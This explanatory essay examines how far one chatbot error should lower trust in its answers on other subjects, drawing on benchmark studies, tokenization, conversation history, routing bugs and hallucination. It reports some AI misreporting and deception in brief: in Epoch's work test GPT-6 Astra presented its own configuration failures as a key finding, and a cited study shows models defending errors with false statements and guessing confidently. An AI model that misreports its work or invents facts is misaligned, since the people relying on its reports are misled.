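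People's names for abilities were also a poor guide to which scores go together. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tested whether a model's results on the other tasks in a group helped predict its result on a given task. The grouping gave no reliable advantage, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. The best description combined a strong general factor with a weaker factor for each benchmark. But their more flexible statistical models still fitted well when they shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random, so questions with the same label had less in common than the label suggests.

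### Old models and new ones

Much of the correlation comes from comparing models of very different quality. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find that scores on different tests are correlated. Epoch AI warns about this in its own data. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another covers only models released since December 2024, and their ranking is more likely to differ from test to test.

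The made-up table shows how large the effect can be. Suppose models A and B are old, and C, D and E are new. The correlation between law and arithmetic scores is 0.72 across all five models but exactly zero across the three new ones. Someone choosing among current chatbots would therefore learn nothing about arithmetic from the law scores, despite the high correlation in the full table.

Researchers can correct for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A model then counts as good only if it scores better than others of its age. Researchers can make a similar correction for size, since larger models tend to score higher on most tests. Four of the studies made one of these corrections.

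| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation, 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share, 5 tests | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of what the tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | Model size | First component's share, 13 tasks | 39% | 27% |

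The general factor shrinks every time but never disappears. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation among the five tests was still 0.71 after the correction. One reason is that developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so models released in the same month still differ a great deal.

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next few months, and 64% from September 2024 on. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specializing, for example by building models that reason at length before they answer. But the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models. With four models and four tests, Krakauer could not check whether the last figure differed from chance. The drop between the first two periods has slightly better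 support, because it also appears on a set of five tests, where the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period.

In Zhu's newer data, from July 2026, the first component still accounted for 79% of the variation across twelve tests. This does not suggest that the general factor has collapsed. The figure is not corrected for release date, so it is not directly comparable with Krakauer's figures for single periods.

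### Full marks, missing scores and near-copies

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When most models score close to 100%, the few points between them depend largely on luck and on mistakes in the test. Correlations with other tests then fall even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. This may explain part of the decline that Krakauer reports, because the four tests were old and the leading models already scored very well on them. For the same reason, a correlation among the five best models on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions would be nearly meaningless, since their scores were all within two points of one another.

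Missing scores also make the correlations less reliable. Krakauer's full table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of its cells are empty, and only 19 models had scores on all five of the main tests. Epoch AI's correlation study included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.7 measured on five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to nearly 1. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single pair, but the same models appear in many pairs, so their peculiarities don't fully average out.

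Some researchers fill the gaps with estimates. For its principal component analysis, Epoch AI replaced each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar results on some tests have similar results on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test. The filled-in scores may therefore make the general factor look stronger than it is.

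A large sample of models can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of the 4,000 models in their data are modified versions or blends of a small number of originals. Kearns used the same collection. If one original is good at both law and arithmetic, hundreds of models derived from it probably are too, and they add little new evidence that ability in the two subjects is correlated.

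These problems push the figure in both directions, so no single correction gives the true value. For standard benchmarks, an average correlation of about 0.7 is well supported across a wide range of models, and 0.5 to 0.7 is plausible among models of similar age or size. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation could be much lower for elementary tasks.

### One ability or work on everything

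A strong general factor does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways it could arise. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want a model that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

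AI systems' abilities can be narrow or broad. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary text and became good at many language tasks that had previously needed specialized programs.

Epoch AI examined what remained after it removed the general factor. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weak at video, visual puzzles and very hard math. A colleague of the author recognized that this pattern described Claude. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

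It treats this as modest evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math as a by-product. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same unevenness in later models. The gap in math may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had math ratings within one point of their general ratings. That could mean their other abilities had begun to help with math, or that Anthropic had worked on math directly.

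A user can judge whether a weak arithmetic score is a bad sign for medicine without knowing whether the two subjects draw on the same ability, as long as developers care about both. The updating formula uses only the correlation, whatever its cause. For example, a company with little money or skill may produce a model that is poor at both subjects even if they draw on different abilities.

The difference matters for tasks that nobody tests or trains for. In a deep world, a strange failure on a riddle should be evidence about the model's medical ability, because both depend on the same underlying ability. In a contingent world, the developer may just have neglected riddles. Benchmark correlations can't show which is true, because they come from tasks that people thought worth measuring. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test that developers could not have trained models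 for follow the general factor, but notes that this is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

### Which users the correlation applies to

The correlation in the updating formula describes a particular user's uncertainty, while benchmark studies describe differences between models. The two match when, as far as the user can tell, their model could be almost any of those in the study. For example, a customer-service chatbot on a store's website may run on an excellent model or on an old, cheap one, and the store may not say which. A blunder makes the cheap model more likely, and a cheap model is probably worse at everything.

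Someone who pays for a leading chatbot and has seen its test results already knows that the model is good overall, so a blunder can't change that view very much. Suppose a model's reliability in each subject differs from its overall level by an amount specific to that subject, and these amounts are unrelated to each other and have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The user expects 90% reliability in each of two subjects and then sees one error in the first.

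| What the user knows about the model | Uncertainty about its overall level (standard deviation) | Correlation between subjects | Drop in the second subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 6 points | 0.69 | 3.6 points |
| It is one of the best current models | 2 points | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Its exact overall level | 0 points | 0 | 0 points |

The subjects are related in the same way in every row. Only the user's knowledge differs, and this alone reduces the drop from 3.6 points to nothing. A correlation of about 0.7 therefore suits the person with the unknown chatbot, but it would exaggerate the effect of the error several times over for the person with the well-tested one.

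The last row applies to few users, because published scores leave some doubt about a model's overall level. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in that group. A high ranking is reliable evidence that a model is strong, but not that it is better than its closest competitors.

For a user who already knows a model's overall ability, the relevant figure is the *residual correlation*, the correlation between two subjects that remains after accounting for that ability. Krakauer estimated it by removing the first component from the scores on five tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is little evidence of the trade-off between skills that Krakauer infers from it, because the method itself produces negative correlations. The first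 component was close to a plain average of the five tests, and removing an average makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a high score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

Individual pairs of tests are more informative than that average. Two tests of difficult reasoning, one in math and one in science, had a residual correlation of 0.59. For grade-school arithmetic and the same science test, the residual correlation was −0.80. These figures come from only 19 models, and the method exaggerates negative values, but they suggest that an error should affect trust more in some subjects than in others, even when the user knows how good the model is overall. A failure in advanced math might reasonably lower trust in the model's physics. If advanced math really has a negative residual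 correlation with some other subject, the same failure should slightly raise the user's expectations of the model in that subject.

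## How uneven a single model is

After a blunder, the residual correlation between subjects is the relevant measure for someone who already knows roughly how good their chatbot is. It measures whether a model that is worse at arithmetic than its general level suggests also tends to be worse than expected at law.

### One error, two users

In a hypothetical group of eight models, four are weak, with a general level of 60%, and four are strong, with a general level of 90%. Each model scores 4 points above or below its general level in arithmetic, and 4 points above or below it in law. Each of the four possible combinations occurs once among the weak models and once among the strong ones.

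| Profile, relative to the model's own level | Weak model: arithmetic, law | Strong model: arithmetic, law |
|---|---|---|
| Better at both | 64%, 64% | 94%, 94% |
| Better at arithmetic only | 64%, 56% | 94%, 86% |
| Better at law only | 56%, 64% | 86%, 94% |
| Worse at both | 56%, 56% | 86%, 86% |

The correlation between arithmetic and law scores is 0.93 across all eight models but zero among the four strong ones. Of those four, the two that are worse at arithmetic average 90% in law, the same as the two that are better at it.

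Suppose a user is using one of the eight models but doesn't know which, and so expects 75% of its legal answers to be right. The model then gets an arithmetic question wrong. Weak models make four times as many arithmetic errors as strong ones, so there is an 80% chance that this model is weak, and the user should now expect only 66% of its legal answers to be right.

A second user sees the same error but already knows that their model is one of the strong ones. They should lower their expectation in arithmetic from 90% to 88.4% and keep their expectation in law at 90%.

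Real residual correlations need not be zero. If the residual correlation in the example were 0.5, the second user's expectation in law would fall by 0.8 points. If the models were also twice as uneven, varying by 8 points around their general level instead of 4, the drop would be 3.2 points. It quadruples because the unevenness doubles in both subjects. The second user therefore needs to know both how uneven models are and whether their weak spots tend to occur together.

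### Counting letters

Some blunders come from a part of the system that matters little in most subjects. The best-known example is that many chatbots used to say the letter r appears twice in "strawberry", when it appears three times.

The cause is how text reaches the model. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" may become a single token or a few pieces. The model receives only the numbers, which don't show how the word is spelled. It can learn spellings from its training text, but this knowledge is patchy. To answer at once, it has to recall the spelling and count the r's without writing anything down.

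Spelling the word out solves most of the problem, because each letter is then its own token and the model can go through them in order. Models that reason at length before answering can do this without being told to, and a model with programming tools can count the letters with one line of code.

The leading models of late 2026 probably get such questions right nearly every time, though the evidence is indirect. The best models did very well on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, but those were of many kinds. Mollick (2026), who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". A small model, or one set to answer instantly, may still miscount.

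A miscount is a good reason to doubt the model on other tasks that depend on exact characters, such as solving an anagram or copying a long part number. These tasks come up in engineering and pharmacy as well as in word games, so the doubt should apply to them in any subject. The miscount has almost no bearing on whether the model correctly answers a legal question, such as whether a landlord can keep a deposit.

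### Riddles with one detail changed

In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some earlier models gave the same answer to a version that states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father.

The original riddle appears many times in the text that models learn from, nearly always with the same answer. The altered version shares most of its words with the original, so the model gives the memorized answer a high probability, and one changed phrase may not be enough to change the model's answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a phrase in elementary-school-level problems and found that some of the best reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, could lose more than half their accuracy.

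The surgeon riddle has become a poor test because people have discussed the altered version online so often that its right answer is probably in the training data. A late-2026 model may well pass it and still fail on a new alteration. Models tested in 2026 had a related weakness. Even the best one in Wu and colleagues' study fell for nearly half of the trick questions.

The riddle is a useful warning if the lease has an unusual clause that reverses the normal rule about repairs, because the model might give the normal rule anyway. With a standard lease, the familiar answer is also the right one.

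### What models know in each subject

If many weaknesses are this local, models of similar overall quality should have different strong and weak subjects. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in how well 36 models recalled facts. The test had 6,000 questions in six subjects: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and math combined. The models could not search the web and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A model's overall score is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong.

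No model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and came first in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the science group. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came 16th overall but seventh in science.

Ranks can make small differences look large. The test averages 1,000 questions per subject, so an accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and two models with close scores could swap places by luck. Comparing a model's law score directly with its health score would also be misleading, since the law questions may be harder for every model. It is more useful to compare its law score with those of other models at its general level.

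The test also shows that a model's knowledge of facts and its ability to recognize when it doesn't know them are separate. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. The other responses in that group are partial answers and admissions that it does not know. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all the questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

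Newer models do much better, but the two abilities still differ. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an overall score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

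Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini, but Gemini's definite answers are more reliable. Leaving partial answers aside, about 93% of them were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. Someone who catches Fable inventing a fact has found a real weakness, and its readiness to guess may well extend across subjects. But it would be wrong to infer that Fable has less knowledge than its competitors.

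General ability predicted these results poorly in 2025. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 did well on a broad index of AI capability but badly on their test, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

### Math, software and office work

Differences between one model's skills can also be large compared with differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in math and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between its math and software engineering ratings is larger than the four-point gap between its overall rating and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

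Astra's weakness in software engineering seems to have lasted into the next version. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. Two organizations with different tests found the same weakness, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. An Astra user who knows about it should not be very surprised by a faulty program, and has little reason to trust the model's biology answers less because of one.

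Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch AI's standards for its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with averages of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

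In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors to the two models discussed above. These successors had the highest ratings on Epoch AI's general index, but none of the six models met the standard for employees. A top rating on a general index was therefore not enough to predict acceptable work on Hong's tasks.

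Astra had tied for the best average, but one of its mistakes in the October round would look glaring to any researcher. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Fable 5.1's performance also varied within a single type of work. It could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow, it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. A user who thinks of both tasks as "making charts" and has seen only one would misjudge the other.

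The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. If all models share a weakness like this, it has little effect on the correlations between their scores, because it doesn't separate one model from another.

### Abilities instead of subjects

The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, warns against relying on factor analysis. If nearly every model of a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis will miss it. The team's alternative, ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), starts with a list of 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences.

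Each question is rated for how much of each ability it demands, using a written scale for that ability. The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, which gives them a profile of the model. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they compare the question's demands with the profile.

They tested these predictions on 15 models from early 2025 or before, using AUROC. This is the chance that the method gives a higher predicted probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The average was only slightly lower for questions from tasks not used to build the predictions (0.80) than for new questions from familiar tasks (0.82). Some of the method's success may come simply from recognizing hard questions, which most models fail.

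If a chatbot calculates a drug dose wrongly, its arithmetic might be weak, which would be a reason to check its rent calculations too, or it might have a gap in its medical knowledge, which would be a reason to check its other medical answers. One wrong dose will rarely show which ability failed.

Test names can mislead in the same way. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks meant to measure with the abilities the questions tested. For nine of them, including versions of the SAT and the LSAT, it found no overlap. This harsh result depends on the team's own definitions, but it supports the earlier finding that people's labels for abilities are a poor guide to which scores go together.

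Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be very uneven, although the ADeLe Team also thinks these two claims are inconsistent. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, while people usually call a model uneven because its strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. If all models had the same strange profile and differed only in overall quality, a single factor would fully describe their differences. A user who already knew that profile would learn nothing from one more example of it.

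### Signs of error inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for evidence that its errors in different subjects share a cause. As a language model answers a question, each stage of its calculation produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right. If a probe trained on trivia also worked on math, the errors in both subjects would have something in common inside the model.

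In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that such probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on but mostly failed on other kinds. The exceptions were tasks that seemed to need similar skills, such as two sets of questions that both required recalling facts. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness.

Later work found broader transfer, but with a similar limit. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado et al., 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using only the model's activations before it began to answer. The probes also predicted the model's success on other knowledge tests, but did much worse on mathematical reasoning. Training on more varied material can help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) used more than 40 sets of questions and got considerably better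 results on kinds of task the probe had not seen.

These studies suggest that failures of factual recall are more closely related to one another than to failures of reasoning. If so, a wrong historical date is more relevant to a question about a statute than an arithmetic mistake is. But the researchers studied open models, mostly much smaller than today's leading ones. Also, a probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence that no shared signal exists, because the probe may have learned something specific to its training questions.

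### One question, several answers

A blunder does not always reveal a weakness, even in its own subject. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in another.

Orgad and colleagues asked their models each question 30 times. On some questions a model was consistently right or consistently wrong, and on others it switched between answers, in some cases giving the right one only occasionally. Strong models seem to vary too. The five best in Kelly and colleagues' test scored over ten points lower, on average, when they had to succeed consistently.

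Total scores hide this variation. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times with some of the models, and the standard deviation of the overall score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. But even if a model had an equal chance of being right or wrong on each of 800 of the 6,000 questions, the standard deviation would be only 0.0047, because the right and wrong answers to those questions would nearly cancel out.

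Suppose a model always fails on 1% of easy questions and slips at random about 1% of the time on the rest, so it gets about 98% right. Any one error then has about a 50% chance of being a random slip. The user can check by asking again in a new conversation. If the second answer is right, the first error was a slip, and if it is wrong, there is a 99% chance that the model always fails on this question. The model that failed the car-wash question 20 times out of 20 plainly fails on it every time. But that is only one question, and a user would need to try others to learn whether the model is weak in the whole subject.

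### Few direct measurements

Very few researchers have measured residual correlations directly, and Krakauer's estimates are rough. Studies that controlled only for a model's size or release date did not account for differences in general ability between models of the same size or age.

Artificial Analysis has collected data that could support a better estimate. Its October 2026 version covered 86 models at launch, each tested in six subjects. A researcher could subtract each model's average from its six scores, then calculate how the differences correlate between subjects. With six subjects, the subtraction alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.2, so a result near that would suggest that weaknesses in different subjects are unrelated. A much higher correlation between law and business, for example, would suggest that weaknesses in those two subjects tend to occur together.

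Even this would be weak evidence about glaring blunders, because the benchmark consists of questions for experts. A direct test would take many models of about the same general ability, measure how often each one fails on easy questions, and check whether those that fail more often also do worse in law or medicine.

Without such a test, users of a well-known model can only work with ranges. If they expect 90% reliability, the model's unevenness is between the 4 and 8 points in the earlier example, and the residual correlation is between 0 and 0.5, then one error in another subject should lower their expectation by about 3 points at most.

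## Failures whose cause reaches across subjects

The limit of about 3 points assumes that the user knows which model is answering and that the earlier error doesn't influence the later answer. But a weaker model may have taken over without the user noticing, or the error may still be in the conversation when the user asks the next question. The estimate also assumes that the error reflects a weakness in one kind of task, such as counting letters. The model may instead have made up an answer it didn't know, or cheated, which it could do in any subject.

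### Errors already in the conversation

Each time a user sends a message, the model normally receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, and predicts what should come next. In the text that models learn from, a page with several mistakes is likely to contain more, so mistakes in a conversation may make further mistakes more probable.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant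 accuracy of 99% per turn would do so 86% of the time.

Long conversations can lower accuracy even when they contain no errors. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the models' previous replies with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that they didn't count an old mistake again. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. The models, including the largest, did worse as the researchers inserted more errors.

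Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have handled each turn independently.

Reasoning helps less when the error concerns the problem the model is working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. Scores typically fell by 10% to 20%. On one set of competition math problems, GPT-5 dropped from 88% to 82%, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. Models generally still did worse even when told that the solution was wrong. Starting a new conversation may therefore work better than telling a chatbot about its blunder and carrying on.

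Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied something closer to everyday use. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving math problems, into pieces, and a program playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions does not by itself explain the drop.

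The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer as new facts arrived. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the rest.

The 39% drop has several causes, so it does not measure the effect of an earlier error. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to any loss of ability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the part that comes from the model's own replies by replaying finished conversations from the same kind of test, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In each replay,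 they replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of just 2.7 points out of 100.

Some models are affected much more than that. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 math problems piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, solved 90% of the problems when its earlier replies were left out of its context and 69% when they were included.

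### From one topic to the next

In all these experiments, the conversation stayed on one task, so they don't show whether the effect persists when a user changes the subject, such as from a car wash to a lease.

Laban and colleagues found one task, translation, on which splitting the instructions did no harm. Two models translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each sentence could be translated more or less separately, so an earlier reply had little bearing on the next. Questions about a lease and a car wash are at least as separate as those sentences.

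Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They tested three open models in long conversations made up of trivia questions from two collections. In some conversations each question resembled the one before it, and in others the questions came in random order. The table shows how often the models were wrong immediately after a wrong answer and immediately after a right one.

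| Questions | Order | Wrong after a wrong answer | Wrong after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Related questions together | 44% | 32% |
| TriviaQA | Random | 36% | 35% |
| Natural Questions | Related questions together | 74% | 62% |
| Natural Questions | Random | 68% | 68% |

After a wrong answer, another was 12 points more likely if the next question was related, and at most 1 point more likely if it was not. The earlier answer accounts for only part of the 12-point rise, because a model that knows little about a topic will get several related questions wrong whatever it said before. When Simhi and colleagues compared one model's answers to the same questions after a right answer and after a wrong one, the gap shrank to about 3 points.

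The same problem affects *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions. GPT-5 answered incorrectly 39% of the time after a wrong answer, but only 6% after a correct one. Some of this difference probably arises because difficult cases produce several difficult questions in a row.

Simhi and colleagues' random questions were all trivia, so they did not test a switch from a riddle to a legal problem. But an effect that nearly vanishes between two unrelated trivia questions would probably not return between less similar subjects. Changing tasks can itself cause problems. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) found that many of the task switches they tested within a conversation significantly lowered the performance of the models of that time.

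### What a new conversation fixes

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier text and its influence on the next answer, unless the chatbot has a memory feature that brings in material from past chats. The user usually loses little. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that models often replied about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. For a long task, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said so far and pasting the result into a new conversation. Reading the summary before pasting it lets the user catch any assumptions the chatbot has added.

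Starting a new conversation cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 81 trivia questions wrong twice in a row, and asking them again in a new chat corrected none of the answers. So a lease answer that stays the same in a new conversation may still be wrong, but the car-wash mistake is no longer a reason to suspect it.

A new conversation can also help a user check a specific claim. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions that models answered wrongly and then defended with false statements. GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes, and the version of ChatGPT they tested 67%. The models could recognize many of these statements as false, but had made them to support what they had already said.

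### A weaker model than the user expects

The name at the top of a chat window does not always show which model is answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a router, a program that picks which version of the model handles each message. According to VentureBeat, the router chose among four versions, from the small "nano" to "pro", and could also turn on a longer reasoning mode. The part that switched between versions failed on launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025).

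Users who judged GPT-5 that day were partly judging the router that chose which model answered them. They also reported mistakes in math and spelling, according to ACS (2025), the Australian Computer Society's news service, but nothing shows that the router caused those mistakes. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

The right model can also run badly. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some users had been getting poor answers from Claude for weeks. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, which produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes made the system pick tokens that should rarely appear in that context, so Thai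 or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English reply. The third was in the software that limits the choice of the next token to the most probable ones.

These faults could affect answers on any subject. A server that inserts a Thai word into a recipe can just as easily damage a sentence about a lease. Such stray characters are therefore strong evidence of a general fault, unlike the car-wash answer.

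Such a fault is more likely to affect a user's next answer if the same server or model handles the question. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so someone who got one bad reply was likely to get more. Suppose a service sends 5% of its users to a weak model that gets 10% of easy questions wrong and 60% of lease questions right. The rest get a strong model that gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 90% of lease questions right. A blunder on an easy question raises the chance that the user has the weak model from 5% to 34%. If the same model answers the next question, expected accuracy on lease questions falls from 88.5% to about 80%. If the service chooses a model afresh for every question, without regard to the subject, expected accuracy stays at 88.5%.

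The simplest check is to see which model the app lists and, if possible, to select the strongest one by hand. Asking the chatbot is less reliable, since it may give the wrong version. The company's status page can help, but it may be updated late. The first of Anthropic's bugs began on August 5, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found the causes on September 12.

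A user can also ask a few questions whose answers they already know. In the example above, five correct answers about leases would lower the chance that they have the weak model from 34% to about 6%. If the answers are bad in several subjects at once, the user should suspect the whole system and try again later or use a different service.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A chatbot that invents a court case or a medical study could do the same in any field. Researchers call such confident inventions hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them partly to how developers train and score models.

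These failures begin when a model learns to predict text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of common words, but other facts are arbitrary, such as a little-known person's birthday. If the model can't tell the true date from false ones, it will sometimes give a false one.

Scoring discourages models from answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Guessing earns about 20 points, and answering "I don't know" earns none. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score about −60, so "I don't know" would score higher.

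The threshold for relying on an answer also applies when a model decides whether to guess. If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making, but if they lose 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to add such penalties. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

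This incentive is the same in law, medicine and history, so a model that guesses in one probably guesses in the others. But it will give false answers only where its knowledge runs out. A model may know the ordinary rule about deposits from thousands of web pages and still invent a city ordinance that few of them mention. After an invented citation, the user should be more suspicious of obscure details in every subject, such as names, dates, case numbers and quotations, but well-known facts deserve much less suspicion.

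There is little evidence on whether models that hallucinate more on one test also do so on others. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results from two tests of factual recall, one about public figures and one on general subjects. The older o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions about public figures and 44% of the general ones, o3 to 33% and 51%, and o4-mini to 48% and 79%. The models rank in the same order on both tests, as we would expect if hallucination were a general habit. But three models from one company are too few to prove much, and o4-mini also knew fewer of the answers, so it had more chances to guess.

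Evidence from inside models suggests that wrong answers have more than one source. Simhi and colleagues compared a model's average activations before different kinds of reply. The averages for refusals and other replies were 34 to 67 degrees apart, while those for right and wrong trivia answers were only 6 to 14 degrees apart. The researchers suggest that hallucination is a broad label for several different failures.

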